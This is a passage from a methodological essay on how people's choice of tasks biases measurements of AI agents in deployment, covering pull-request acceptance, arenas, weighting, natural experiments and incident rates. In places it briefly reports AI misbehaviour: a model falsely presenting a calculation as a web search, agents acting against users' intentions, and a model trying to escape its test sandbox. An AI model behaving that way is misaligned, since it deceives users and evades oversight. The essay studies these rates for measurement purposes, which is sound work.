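The strictest filter keeps 44% of Copilot's pull requests but only 9% of Codex's, mainly because 98% of Codex's drew no comments. The filter can also reverse a ranking. For changes to tests, Codex's acceptance rate is 84% and Devin's is 50% when all pull requests count, but after filtering, Codex's is 60% and Devin's is 65%.

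Neither count is clearly right. Feedback comes after the agent has written the code, so counting only changes that received feedback probably selects those that somebody had doubts about. Counting every change includes some that nobody examined. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (Russo, 2026) found that 58% of the merged agent pull requests in this subset were merged within six minutes of opening. Amplifying's *Coding Agents*, a more recent count in which Claude Code leads with 91.5%, warns that a high merge rate with little review means the agent is merging its own work.

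The products also opened pull requests at different stages. Codex let users review its work privately and open a pull request only if they liked it, whereas Copilot opened a draft as soon as someone gave it a task. Suppose each agent attempts 100 tasks and does 60 of them well. All 100 of Copilot's attempts become pull requests, and 60% succeed. If Codex's users discard 30 of its 40 bad attempts, only 70 become pull requests, and 86% succeed.

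A rejected pull request isn't always a failed task, either. According to the summary of earlier studies in *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026), most rejections in one hand-checked sample came from reviewers abandoning the pull request, duplicates, and failing builds or tests. Only failing builds or tests clearly reflect on the agent's code.

### Differences between projects

Some projects accept almost all pull requests and others almost none. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) examines changes to the files that configure servers and networks. Undisclosed agents, whose pull requests looked like a person's, had an acceptance rate 8.5 percentage points higher than people did. When compared with people in the same project, their rate was 4.0 points lower. These agents must have worked more often in projects that accept most changes.

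The choice of agent can be the hidden factor in a comparison. In *Reliable Mining of Heterogeneous AI Coding-Agent Data* (2026), pull requests that credit a co-author have an acceptance rate 22 percentage points lower than the rest. But the rate is 42 points higher with a co-author among Copilot's pull requests, and 27 points higher among Devin's. Codex produced half of all the pull requests, and most of its pull requests were accepted. It rarely credited a co-author, so it raised the average for the group without one. When Codex is excluded, pull requests with a co-author have an acceptance rate 24 points higher than those without.

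Comparing agents within the same project would remove differences between projects, but Russo reports that only 8.3% of the projects in AIDev's popular subset received pull requests from two or more of the five agents. Those projects may also be unusual, since most teams seem to settle on one agent.

The closest measure of trust in these records is a project's history with an agent. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of fixes for slow code, finds that projects accepted 37% of fixes from an agent that was new to them, and 70% from an agent that already had at least 20 pull requests merged there. Maintainers may have come to trust the agent, or it may have stayed in use only in projects that suited it. Adjusting for this history would be a mistake when comparing agents' abilities, because better agents get more pull requests merged.

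### Matching the same request

Researchers can avoid adjusting for types of task by looking for cases where two systems received the same task. Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues (2026) did this in *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* with two products from the AI company Perplexity. Search answers questions, while Computer is an agent that can also run code, create files and operate other software. People use the two for different work. In a sample of requests from people who used both, 76% of those sent to Computer required analysis, evaluation or creation, compared with 55% of those sent to Search.

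To find comparable requests, Yang and colleagues converted the first message of each session into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then looked for pairs in which the same user had sent nearly identical messages to both products. They required a similarity above 0.99, where 1 is a perfect match, so the paired messages differed in little more than punctuation and spacing. This gave them a sample of 10,000 pairs from 8,357 users.

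In the matched sessions, Computer worked for an average of 26 minutes and Search for 33 seconds. Yang and colleagues also had a model rate how dissatisfied users seemed from what they wrote next, such as a correction or a repeated question. Users showed some dissatisfaction with 10.8% of Computer's responses and 16.6% of Search's.

Matching removed differences in both the user and the wording of the opening request, which none of the pull-request studies did. But it didn't account for why someone sent the same request twice. Suppose each product satisfies 80% of users, and people try Computer only when Search has let them down. Every matched Search session would then be a failure, while perhaps 80% of the matched Computer sessions would succeed. Yang and colleagues didn't match on which product came first. Comparing the pairs that began with Search with those that began with Computer would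 show how much this matters.

The comparison also includes only Computer sessions in which the agent took some action, such as running code, so it could leave out sessions in which Computer should have acted but didn't. The dissatisfaction ratings cover only sessions with more than one message, so they miss people who got a bad answer and left.

The paper's most striking result, that Computer cut the time for a task from 269 minutes to 36, depends more on assumptions than on matching. Yang and colleagues estimated how long a person using Search would need by adding up minutes assigned to each action Computer took, such as 15 for creating a file, rather than by timing people. They allowed ten minutes for supervising Computer. If Computer created three files where a person would create one, the estimate for the person would still include the time for all three. A language model given only the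 request produced a similar estimate of 227 minutes, which is some reassurance. PPC Land, a marketing news site, points out that three of the paper's four authors work for Perplexity.

The matched pairs also provide no evidence about tasks that people would send only to Computer. Among the sampled Computer requests, 23% involved at least one occupational task that never appeared in the same users' Search requests. Yang and colleagues suspect that Computer's advantage is larger on these tasks. That's plausible, but it's also plausible that Computer fails at them more often.

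### Votes in chatbot arenas

Public chatbot arenas mostly avoid the problem of people choosing different tasks for different systems. A visitor types a prompt, two unnamed models chosen at random answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. Trust in a particular model can't affect which prompts it gets, because visitors write the prompt before they know which models will answer.

Arenas usually turn votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model:

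chance that B beats A = 1 / (1 + e^(a − b))

Here a and b are the two models' ratings. The ratings still depend on the prompts visitors bring. Suppose A and B are equally good on easy prompts, but B wins 80% of votes on hard ones. If a tenth of prompts are hard, B wins 53% of votes overall. If half are hard, it wins 65%, and the gap between their ratings is about five times as large. So if visitors come to trust chatbots in general and bring harder prompts, the ratings could spread out even though the models haven't changed.

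Random assignment also makes only the first prompt independent of which systems are being compared. If a visitor continues the conversation before voting, they choose the next message after seeing both answers. A vote records which answer the visitor preferred, not whether it was correct.

### Propensity weighting

Standardisation becomes impractical with many features, because most combinations of features contain few tasks or none. *Propensity weighting* replaces the combinations with a single number, the estimated chance that a task with given features goes to a particular system. It then weights each task by the inverse of the estimated chance that the task would go to the system that received it.

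With only one feature, the result is the same as before. Of the 357 kidney patients with small stones, 87 had open surgery, so each of them counts as 357/87, or about 4.1 patients. Of the 343 with large stones, 263 had open surgery, so each counts as about 1.3. The weighted number of successes is:

81 · (357/87) + 192 · (343/263) ≈ 583 out of 700, or 83.3%

A software team could estimate the chances from the length of the bug report, the part of the program involved and the hours an engineer expects the fix to take. For the weights to work, these features must capture everything that affects both which agent gets the bug and whether the fix succeeds. If engineers send a bug to the second agent because it reminds them of a difficult one from last year, and nobody records that reason, weighting can't correct for it.

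Every kind of task must also have a reasonable chance of going to either system. If the team sends one payment bug in 200 to the first agent, that bug counts as 200, and the estimate could depend on whether the agent got lucky with it. *Percutaneous Nephrolithotomy vs Ureteroscopy for Kidney Stones in Children* used propensity weights to compare a keyhole procedure with one that reaches the stone through the urinary tract. The estimated success rate was 67% for the keyhole procedure (interval 46% to 88%) and 73% for the other (interval 69% to 77%). An interval as wide as the first usually means that few patients were comparable, or that a handful of them received much of the weight.

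### Estimating difficulty and ability together

Item response models can't be used to distinguish a more capable system from one that received easier tasks if the systems have no tasks in common. Giving the systems some of the same tasks solves this. Suppose both of the team's agents attempt the same set of similarly difficult bugs, and the first fixes 50% of them and the second 88%. On the scale of the threshold model, where success depends on ability minus difficulty, the second agent is 2 points more able. If it fixes half of the bugs that only it received, those bugs must be 2 points harder than the shared ones. Under the model, the first agent would fix about 12% of them.

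The two agents don't need to have any tasks in common. If each has worked on some of the same bugs as a third agent, the model can link all three, although errors accumulate along the chain.

This approach assumes that a bug hard for one agent is equally hard for the other, and results from real agents often contradict that. It also assumes that the reason both agents attempted a bug is unrelated to their results. In ordinary work, two agents usually attempt the same bug because the first one failed. The first agent would then have a 0% success rate on the shared bugs, however good it was, and the model would badly underrate it. A team could avoid this by choosing the shared bugs before either agent starts.

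### Bounds and sensitivity analysis

*Bounds* give the range of answers that the data allow, not a single estimate. In the threshold model's example, A attempts the easier half of the tasks and B the harder half, and each succeeds at 71.7%. Nobody knows how A would do on the harder half. If A failed every task there, its success rate on the full set would be 35.9%, and if it succeeded at every one, 85.9%. The same limits apply to B, so the difference between the systems could be anywhere from 50 points in A's favour to 50 points in B's.

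This range narrows a great deal under the weak assumption that each system does at least as well on the easier half as on the harder half. A then scores at most 71.7% on the full set and B at least 71.7%, so B is between 0 and 50 points better. The true figure in the example is 33. The team can therefore conclude that B is at least as good as A without estimating any difficulties, provided it has correctly judged which half is harder for the agents.

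People can probably judge how hard tasks will be for an AI agent on average, though not for every task. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long computer tasks, compares agents' performance with the time skilled people would need. Agents had difficulty with 76% of the tasks that would take a person more than two hours, 57% of medium-length tasks and 44% of those under half an hour. Longer tasks were more often hard, as expected, but a team that treated every short task as easy would often be wrong.

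*Sensitivity analysis* starts from an adjusted result and calculates how large an unmeasured difference would have to be to explain it. In the simplest version:

error = (difference in how common the hidden feature is) · (its effect on success)

In the study of server and network files, agents that worked without disclosure had an acceptance rate 4 points below people's in the same project. A hidden feature that lowers acceptance by 20 points, such as an unclear request, would explain the whole gap if it were 20 points more common among the agents' changes. Such a difference is plausible, so the gap is weak evidence that the agents wrote worse code.

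The 40-percentage-point gap between Codex and Copilot is harder to explain by difficulty alone. A task feature that lowered acceptance by 60 percentage points would have to be 67 percentage points more common among Copilot's pull requests to account for the gap. Opening pull requests at an earlier stage could be a cause this unevenly distributed, because it could affect nearly all of Copilot's pull requests and few of Codex's. Sensitivity analysis can show how strong a hidden cause must be to explain a gap, but people still have to judge whether such a cause is likely.

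### Results that exist only for chosen cases

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) examines a version of this difficulty in bail decisions. Researchers can observe whether a defendant returns to court only if the judge releases them. A test of whether an algorithm would make better decisions than judges therefore lacks results for jailed defendants. The judge may also have noticed something in the courtroom that isn't in the file, so released and jailed defendants with similar files can still differ.

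The same is true of delegation to AI, since a team learns how an agent does only on the bugs it is given. Reviewers then choose which of the agent's changes to merge. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) reports that projects later reversed 6.1% of Codex's changes, about half the rate for people's. But a project can reverse only the changes it merged, so the low rate could reflect careful reviewers as well as good code.

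Lakkaraju and colleagues use the differences in how often judges release defendants. They start with the defendants whom the most lenient judges released, and work out what would have happened if an algorithm had jailed the riskiest of them. A team could use differences between its engineers in a similar way. Suppose two engineers each receive 100 bugs drawn at random from the same pool. The wary engineer hands 50 to the agent, which fixes 45. The trusting engineer hands over 90, and the agent fixes 60. If the trusting engineer hands over the same kinds of bugs as the wary one plus 40 harder ones, the agent fixed 15 of those 40, or about 38%.

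This fails if managers give the trusting engineer easier bugs, or if the two engineers disagree about which bugs suit the agent. It also provides no information about the ten bugs that even the trusting engineer kept.

*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that standard corrections for selection often fail here, even if the data include everything the experts knew. When experts always make the same decision about some kind of case, the data contain no similar cases with known results to use in its place. The paper proposes adding such cases to the data and assigning them the result implied by the experts' decision. For example, if no engineer ever lets an agent change the database, the team would record such changes as failures.

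Recording untested work as failures makes sense if the engineers all withhold it because they know the agent can't do it. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* states this condition. But the engineers could also withhold the work because they all wrongly assume, for example, that whatever is hard for people is hard for an AI. Recording it as failures would then count their distrust as evidence against the agent.

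### When two systems share no comparable tasks

If the first agent never receives a hard bug and the second never receives an easy one, there are no pairs to match, and standardisation has no rate for half of the cells. Propensity weighting would require dividing by a probability of zero. An item response model can fit the results equally well with either agent rated as more able. Bounds can still be calculated, but they are too wide to use without the assumption about easy and hard tasks.

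Regression is more dangerous because it usually produces an estimate even where there are no data. Suppose the team has independent difficulty ratings and sees the first agent's success rate fall from 88% on its easiest bugs, at difficulty 0, to 50% on its hardest, at difficulty 2. A curve fitted to these results would predict 12% at difficulty 4, even though the agent has never attempted a bug that hard. This prediction happens to be correct in the threshold model. A real agent might do much better because the harder bugs only take longer, or fail every time because they need access to a system it can't reach. The fitted curve would be the same in both cases.

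Even a small overlap in tasks makes the comparison more informative. If the team gave the first agent 20 randomly chosen hard bugs and it fixed six, its success rate on hard bugs would probably lie between 12% and 54%. That range is wide, but all of it is below the second agent's 70%.

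## Random assignment, replayed tasks and natural experiments

Giving the first agent 20 randomly chosen hard bugs is a small randomised experiment. An AI company can run a much larger one by waiting until a user has written a request and then choosing at random which model answers it. The user's trust in a particular model then can't affect the request, as in chatbot arenas.

Hiding the model's name afterwards also helps. An engineer who knows that the weaker model wrote a fix may check it more closely and repair more of its mistakes, which would make the two models look more alike. Some users may still recognise a model by its speed or style.

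Even with random assignment, people decide which answers to judge. Chi, Chen and colleagues (2025) built *Copilot Arena*, a tool that shows developers code suggestions from two models inside their own editor. It served more than 4.5 million suggestions but collected only about 11,000 judgements, so developers compared fewer than one suggestion in 100. Its model rankings differed from those of other evaluations. Chi and colleagues attribute the difference to their more realistic tasks, but developers may also have judged mainly the suggestions they cared about.

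### The same request and later requests

A better model changes the answers to current requests immediately and, over time, changes what people ask for. In the threshold model, suppose users send system A, which has ability 2, tasks of difficulty 0 to 2. If the company secretly sends half of those requests to system B, which has ability 4, A succeeds on 71.7% of the requests it receives and B on 94.6%.

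Suppose the company instead gives some users B for six months. They learn what it can do and move to tasks of difficulty 2 to 4, where it succeeds 71.7% of the time:

long-run change = change on the same requests + change from sending different requests

0 = 22.9 − 22.9

A company deciding which model should answer today's requests needs the 22.9-point figure. To estimate the better model's long-term value to users, it would do better to measure the work they finish, perhaps in skilled hours, because the success rate shows none of the benefit.

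### Randomising requests, users or teams

| Unit | Question it answers | Main cost | Remaining bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Which model does better on the requests people send now? | Running both models for the same people | Experience with both models shapes later requests |
| User | How do results differ after people adapt to one model? | Many more users | Users learn from colleagues or drop out |
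| Team | What happens when a whole group adapts? | Many teams, for months | Teams may drop out or learn from other teams |

Randomly assigning each request to A or B can distort which tasks users send later. If users unknowingly get A and B equally often, they may come to believe they are using a single system of ability 3 and send it tasks of difficulty 1 to 3. A would succeed at 50.0% of those tasks and B at 86.8%, a gap of 37 points instead of 23. The company could avoid this by counting only each user's first request in the experiment, but it would lose most of its data.

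Randomising by user needs more data because people differ so much. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, found that differences between developers accounted for about 42% of the variation in whether pull requests were merged within a week. If each developer opens ten pull requests, the number needed for the same precision rises by a factor of:

(1 + 9 · 0.42) / (1 − 0.42) ≈ 8

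The comparison is with an experiment that randomises pull requests within each developer's work.

*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes experiments that randomise by user. For each one, the researchers drew a new sample of a small fraction of eligible users and split it equally between the new model and the one already in use. They don't multiply the gains from successive experiments into a total. New samples keep one test from contaminating the next, but they also mean that nobody spends several experiments in a row adapting to the same model.

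*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* combines three experiments in which companies gave randomly chosen developers an assistant that suggests code. Across 4,867 developers, using the assistant raised the number of completed tasks by 26% (interval roughly 6% to 46%). People who get access to a tool may not use it. At one company, according to Hua, only 44% of the developers who were offered the assistant adopted it within 29 weeks.

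Researchers compare everyone who was offered the tool with everyone who wasn't, because comparing adopters with everyone else would reintroduce self-selection. They then divide the difference by the share of people offered the tool who used it. If the offer raises average output by 4.4% and 44% of the developers offered the tool use it, the effect on users is 10%, provided the offer has no effect on the rest.

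Colleagues also tell one another what an agent can do. If half a team has B, the other half may hear that B fixed a payment fault and give A a similar task. Randomising whole teams prevents most of this, but a company with six teams has only six units to randomise, however many bugs the teams fix.

### Replaying recorded requests

A company can also give another model requests that people have already sent. This costs little, puts no user at risk and shows how the other model would have answered them.

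The result depends on whose requests the researchers replay. When Jahani and colleagues gave DALL-E 3 the prompts that people had written for DALL-E 2, the images became more similar to the target by 0.0084, about half of the total gain of 0.0164. But on DALL-E 2, prompts written for DALL-E 3 increased similarity by only 0.0020 over the original prompts. With those newer prompts, switching from DALL-E 2 to DALL-E 3 increased similarity by 0.0144, nearly 90% of the total gain. Replaying old requests can therefore understate how much a better model helps once people have adapted to it.

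*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) used replay at OpenAI to forecast how often a new model would misbehave. The researchers randomly sampled ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. Another model checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about using a tool. After the release, the researchers ran the same checks on real conversations with the new model.

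The study analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. When the rate of a type of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. For the types that OpenAI's usual set of deliberately difficult prompts also covers, replay was correct 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts.

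Predicting the exact rate was harder. For GPT-5.4, replay was more accurate in only 11 of 20 categories than assuming that nothing would change. It predicted that the model would use its browser as a calculator while falsely presenting this as a search in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the actual figure was 35.2.

Williams and colleagues also measured how much of the error came from changes in what people asked. They replayed GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own release and on conversations from GPT-5.2's release. If the replay software had perfectly matched the real product, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21, so changes in the conversations mattered less than flaws in the simulation. But the study excluded business accounts, the API, Codex and conversations with attached files, which probably contain much of the difficult work people delegate. The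 shift in tasks could be larger there.

Long sessions are harder to replay because the user's later messages respond to the first model's replies. Suppose an agent blames the wrong file for the payment fault, and the engineer tells it to look at the refund code. Replaying from that message gives the new agent a correction for a mistake it might not have made. Replaying from the start avoids this, but the engineer's recorded messages may no longer make sense after the new agent's first reply. Researchers can have a language model play the engineer, but the result then depends on how well that model imitates an engineer.

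In preliminary tests, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns didn't meaningfully improve their forecasts. They were looking for misbehaviour in single replies, though, and whether an agent fixes a bug depends on the whole session.

Agents also act on files and network services that may have changed since the original session. Williams and colleagues had a model imitate the agent's tool responses for about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI staff used Codex. At first, a judge shown a real and a simulated continuation mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about the same as guessing, when the imitating model had the original session, the code as it stood at the time, examples of past tool responses and read-only network access. A convincing simulation could still give the wrong success rate, especially if the new agent takes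 very different actions from the old one.

Replay also leaves out tasks that people never sent. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that any selection in the original records carries over to the replay. If the team never trusted its old agent with a payment fault, replaying the log won't show whether a new agent could fix one.

### Releases, outages and changed defaults

A *natural experiment* uses an outside event that changes people's circumstances much as random assignment would. Researchers don't have to set it up, but they can't choose when it happens or what else changes at the same time. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) adds that natural experiments often lack detailed data on individual tasks.

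Unannounced changes to an AI system are the most useful for measuring ability, because the system changes at once while users' trust takes time to adjust. In the threshold model, the success rate rose from 71.7% to 86.8% before users noticed the improvement. A publicised launch can hide such a gain by leading users to send harder tasks straight away.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes from spring 2026 that researchers could use as natural experiments, though some would work better than others. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code and told users in the product. Most kept the new default, but anyone with a hard task could raise it, so the setting would still depend partly on the task.

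From 26 March to 10 April, a bug kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. Users didn't know about the one-hour limit, so a researcher could compare sessions resumed after 55 minutes with sessions resumed after 65. Making the same comparison for sessions before 26 March would show whether the two groups normally differ. The result would measure the harm from losing earlier reasoning, but only in sessions that people left and came back to.

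On 16 April, Anthropic released Opus 4.7 and added an instruction to keep answers short. The instruction harmed coding quality, and Anthropic removed it four days later. Comparing the week before the release with the week after would mix the effects of the model and the instruction.

Hua studied a much larger interruption. On 12 June 2026, a US export control directive cut off access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days. Most of its users switched to Opus 4.8, which scored 10.8 points lower on a coding benchmark. Hua followed 297 developers who had used Fable 5 in the three days before the suspension, and compared them with 8,908 who used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5:

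effect = (Fable 5 users' rate with access − their rate without it) − (the other developers' change over the same periods)

Access to the newer model raised the share of pull requests merged within a week by an estimated 1.4 percentage points (interval −1.4 to +4.3). Hua suggests that developers mostly delegate tasks the older model could already do. That would fit the threshold model if users were cautious, because both systems would then succeed at almost every task they were given.

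But the measure had little room to show an improvement. Before Fable 5's release, these developers already merged about 93% of their pull requests within a week, so a gain of 4.3 points would remove more than half of the remaining failures. In a sample Hua examined, the person who opened the pull request had also merged it in 95% of cases. The share of the developers' pull requests that credited Claude fell from 16.5% to 6.7%, so they may also have moved some work to other tools during the suspension.

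Hua also compared the week before and the week after each of five ordinary upgrades, and found a change of −0.9 points (interval −1.9 to +0.2). The length of descriptions, the number of files they mentioned and the share of new features hardly changed, so Hua concludes that developers didn't give the new models harder tasks. All three are weak measures of difficulty, and a week may be too short for people to change what they delegate.

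A longer study, Melas-Kyriazi's *Better AI models enable more ambitious work*, describes how developers at 500 companies used the code editor Cursor from July 2025 to March 2026, a period that included the releases of Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Developers first sent more requests of similar complexity, and began sending more complex ones only after four to six weeks. Over the whole period, low-complexity messages rose by 22% and high-complexity messages by 68%. The study had no comparison group, so it can't rule out other causes, but the delay is what one would expect if trust adjusts slowly.

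When a company gives a tool to some people before others, ideally in random order, those still waiting can serve as a comparison group. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) examines Microsoft's rollout of Claude Code and a similar GitHub tool. It compares engineers who used either tool between 5 and 11 January with engineers who never did, and finds a lasting rise in merged pull requests. A common start date limits people's choice of when to adopt, but they still choose whether to adopt.

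### When developers choose to adopt

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) uses data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers to study three generations of AI tools. Autocomplete suggests code as a person types, interactive agents work alongside the developer, and autonomous agents work alone until they finish a task. The researchers matched each adopter with a similarly active developer who opened a pull request on the same date one year earlier and never adopted the tool. Using the previous year avoids comparing adopters with people who use AI without leaving a public trace.

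For each week, they calculated:

effect = adopter's output / adopter's earlier average − match's output / match's earlier average

The effects 21 to 30 weeks after adoption were much larger for code than for finished software:

| Output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% |
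| Releases | +10% | +20% |

Demirer and colleagues estimate a cumulative rise in commits of about 40% with autocomplete, 140% with autocomplete and interactive agents, and 180% with all three generations of tools. Releases rose by only 30%. They attribute the difference to work that people still have to do, such as reviewing code. Some of the extra commits may also be small or unimportant changes that developers wouldn't have made by hand.

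These figures are averages of each developer's percentage change. With interactive agents, commits rose by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and 62% among the most active, so total commits rose by a smaller percentage than the average.

The main objection is that developers choose when to adopt, perhaps at the start of a big project. Demirer and colleagues tested for this with two products that don't use AI. Commits jumped when developers subscribed to GitHub Pro or began using Docker, a tool for packaging software. The increase later disappeared for GitHub Pro and settled at 23% for Docker. Even if timing explained all of Docker's increase and added as much to the result for interactive agents, 86 of the 109 percentage points would remain.

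That rules out the simplest version of the objection. But people who trust an agent to build a whole app may adopt it just when they have one to build, whereas nobody expects Docker to build an app for them. The study shows fairly convincingly that output rose after adoption, but it can't show how much output would have changed if the same developers had received the tools at random times.

### Fixed tasks and short experiments

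Researchers can give all participants the same tasks instead of letting them choose. In *CentaurEval* (2025), 45 participants each solved four programming tasks, two alone and two with AI. Each task appeared equally often in both conditions, so differences in difficulty cancelled out. The comparison shows how much AI helps with those four tasks. But researchers have to design the tasks and pay for people's time, and they may leave out the work people would most want AI for.

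After developers withheld tasks from its second trial, METR proposed shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay. These would cost more per hour but would estimate AI's effect on people's own work. Developers might withhold fewer tasks if they had to do tedious jobs without AI for only a few days. But they could also postpone the worst jobs until the experiment ended, and a few days is too short to show how growing trust changes what they attempt.

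METR also considered having each developer use AI on all of their tasks or none of them. Developers would then have less reason to withhold particular tasks, but those who rely most on AI would be more likely to refuse to take part. This design would also need more developers to detect the same effect.

### What a deployment study should report

A study of ordinary use can't always randomise tasks, but it can give readers enough information to judge how much task choice affects its results. At a minimum, it should report:

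- who chose the tasks and the system for each one, and whether users knew which system they had
- what counts as one task, and which tasks are missing, such as abandoned sessions
- how many tasks each system received at each level of difficulty, rated from the opening request without seeing the result
- the success rate at each level, who judged success, and how often people corrected the system along the way
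- for comparisons over time, how the tasks and users changed, with separate results for people present throughout.

The software team could fit most of this into one small table. The team should also record why each bug went to a particular agent, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends, so that researchers can later account for those choices. An engineer can note the reason in a few words when assigning the bug, but will probably have forgotten it six months later.

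## What incident rates in deployment say about safety

A low rate of harmful errors may mean that an AI system is safe, or that people haven't yet trusted it with much that could go badly wrong. Suppose a company's agent causes harm in 2% of high-stakes tasks, such as changing payment code, and in 0.1% of all others. If high-stakes tasks make up a tenth of its work, its overall rate is:

0.10 · 2% + 0.90 · 0.1% = 0.29%

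Users see a good record and hand over more of their important work, until high-stakes tasks make up 40% of the total. The company then releases a successor that is half as likely to cause harm on either kind of task:

| | High-stakes share | Harm in high-stakes tasks | Harm in other tasks | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, at first | 10% | 2% | 0.1% | 0.29% |
| Original, later | 40% | 2% | 0.1% | 0.86% |
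| Successor | 40% | 1% | 0.05% | 0.43% |

On the original's first mix of tasks, the successor would have had an incident rate of about 0.15%. Anyone who compares its actual record with the original's early one will think safety has got worse, because the successor's rate is higher whenever high-stakes tasks make up more than about a quarter of its work.

The successor still causes more harm overall, with 430 harmful errors in 100,000 tasks compared with the original's 290 at first. Insurers need this overall rate because they have to pay for the damage, but an engineer choosing between the two agents needs to compare their rates on each kind of task.

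### What people let agents do

In its 2026 study of agent autonomy, Anthropic had Claude rate 998,481 tool calls on the API. A tool call is a single action, such as running a command or sending a message. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. About 73% appeared to involve a person in some way, and only 0.8% seemed to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer.

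Claude also scored each action from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, and Anthropic averaged the scores over groups of similar actions. Few groups scored high on both. Automated cryptocurrency trading averaged 2.2 for risk and 7.7 for autonomy, and retrieving patients' medical records averaged 4.4 for risk and 3.2 for autonomy.

These figures describe what agents had the opportunity to do, not how often they caused harm. But they suggest why a harm rate from such traffic might be low. People could undo most of the actions, and safeguards may have stopped some of the worst. If an agent attempts something harmful in 2% of high-stakes tasks and reviewers stop nine attempts in ten, the recorded harm rate is 0.2%. It would rise to 2% if users came to trust the agent and dropped the review.

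Anthropic notes that the data come from one company over a few months, and that the figure for human involvement is an upper bound. It couldn't see whether customers reviewed an agent's work in their own software, or tell real use from tests. It suspects that many of the riskiest actions were security evaluations.

The sample also counts actions rather than tasks, so longer tasks carry more weight. If an agent makes 124 edits and then emails a customer in each task, every task includes an irreversible action, but only 0.8% of the agent's actions are irreversible. Anthropic also left out groups of actions that came from only a few customers, which could hide the newest high-stakes uses.

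### Deployment overhang

Anthropic concludes that users give models less autonomy than the models can handle, and calls this gap a *deployment overhang*. Part of its evidence is how long Claude Code works before stopping. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of this time rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. It rose smoothly instead of jumping with each new model, which Anthropic takes as a sign that existing models could already do more than people let them. But Anthropic was also improving the product daily, and its users were changing. The figure fell somewhat after mid-January, while the number of users was doubling.

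Anthropic also compares the agent's running time in these stretches, then about 42 minutes at the 99.9th percentile, with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time at tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. If Opus 4.5 were seven times as fast as a person, it would finish a five-hour task in about 43 minutes and the gap would disappear, but if it were only twice as fast, it would need two and a half hours and a large gap would remain. A task can also span several stretches.

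Anthropic acknowledges that the two measures aren't directly comparable, and says in a footnote that it doesn't attempt to reason across them. In the main text, however, it says that together they suggest users' trust lags behind what models can handle. The comparison can't establish that this gap exists, let alone how large it is.

A 50% chance of success is also a strange standard for what a model can "handle" when mistakes have serious consequences. METR says in its note on the limits of time horizons that it can't estimate them at 99% reliability without much larger and better benchmarks. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models on two benchmarks for qualities such as consistency between runs and the ability to recognise likely failure. Reliability had improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, even as accuracy rose.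 An overhang seems plausible for work where mistakes do little harm, but users' caution may be about right for high-stakes work.

### Incident counts without a denominator

Public lists of AI incidents rarely include the number of tasks that went well. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* describes 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against users' intentions. METR found 18 of them in its own capability tests. Another 21 came from the system cards Anthropic publishes about its new models, so a company that disclosed nothing would have looked better on this list. METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or didn't report.

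Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, collected 487 public records of agent failures and vulnerabilities. Among cases in which a generative system acted, 8% of those involving assistants caused actual harm, compared with 54% of those involving fully autonomous systems. This gap is weak evidence that autonomy makes agents more harmful, because the records of fully autonomous systems include far more real attacks and spontaneous failures. In the whole registry, 179 of the 202 records of such events involved harm, compared with only 5 of the 285 from vulnerability reports and research demonstrations. Kumar and colleagues therefore warn against using the registry to estimate failure rates.

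Large incident counts can be just as hard to interpret. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents of problematic behaviour, from both internal tests and real use. Companies run hundreds of thousands of tests or more, so even a small failure rate produces thousands of incidents. Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox, a closed test environment, in 1.5% of one set of runs. But Anthropic designed those tasks so that they could only be solved by escaping, so the figure doesn't show how often the model would try in ordinary work.

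Dividing incidents by total use is better, but it can still mislead. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) compares an index of incidents with an index of AI use and finds that use is growing substantially faster. The incident index mixes actual harm with lawsuits and with misuse that companies stopped. Even with a perfect count of incidents, a falling rate wouldn't show that AI was getting safer, because the mix of tasks can change. Suppose the company with the original agent adds 400,000 low-stakes tasks to its first 100,000. Use grows fivefold and harmful errors rise from 290 to 690, so the rate falls from 0.29% to 0.14% even though the agent hasn't changed.

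### Rates for each kind of task

A better report would divide the number of harmful events by *exposure*. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) defines exposure as the opportunity for harm to occur. It first specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which events count as harm and over what period. In one example, exposure is the number of conversations in which Americans seek support from a chatbot about suicide or self-harm, and harm is the number of those conversations in which the chatbot encourages either or fails to discourage it.

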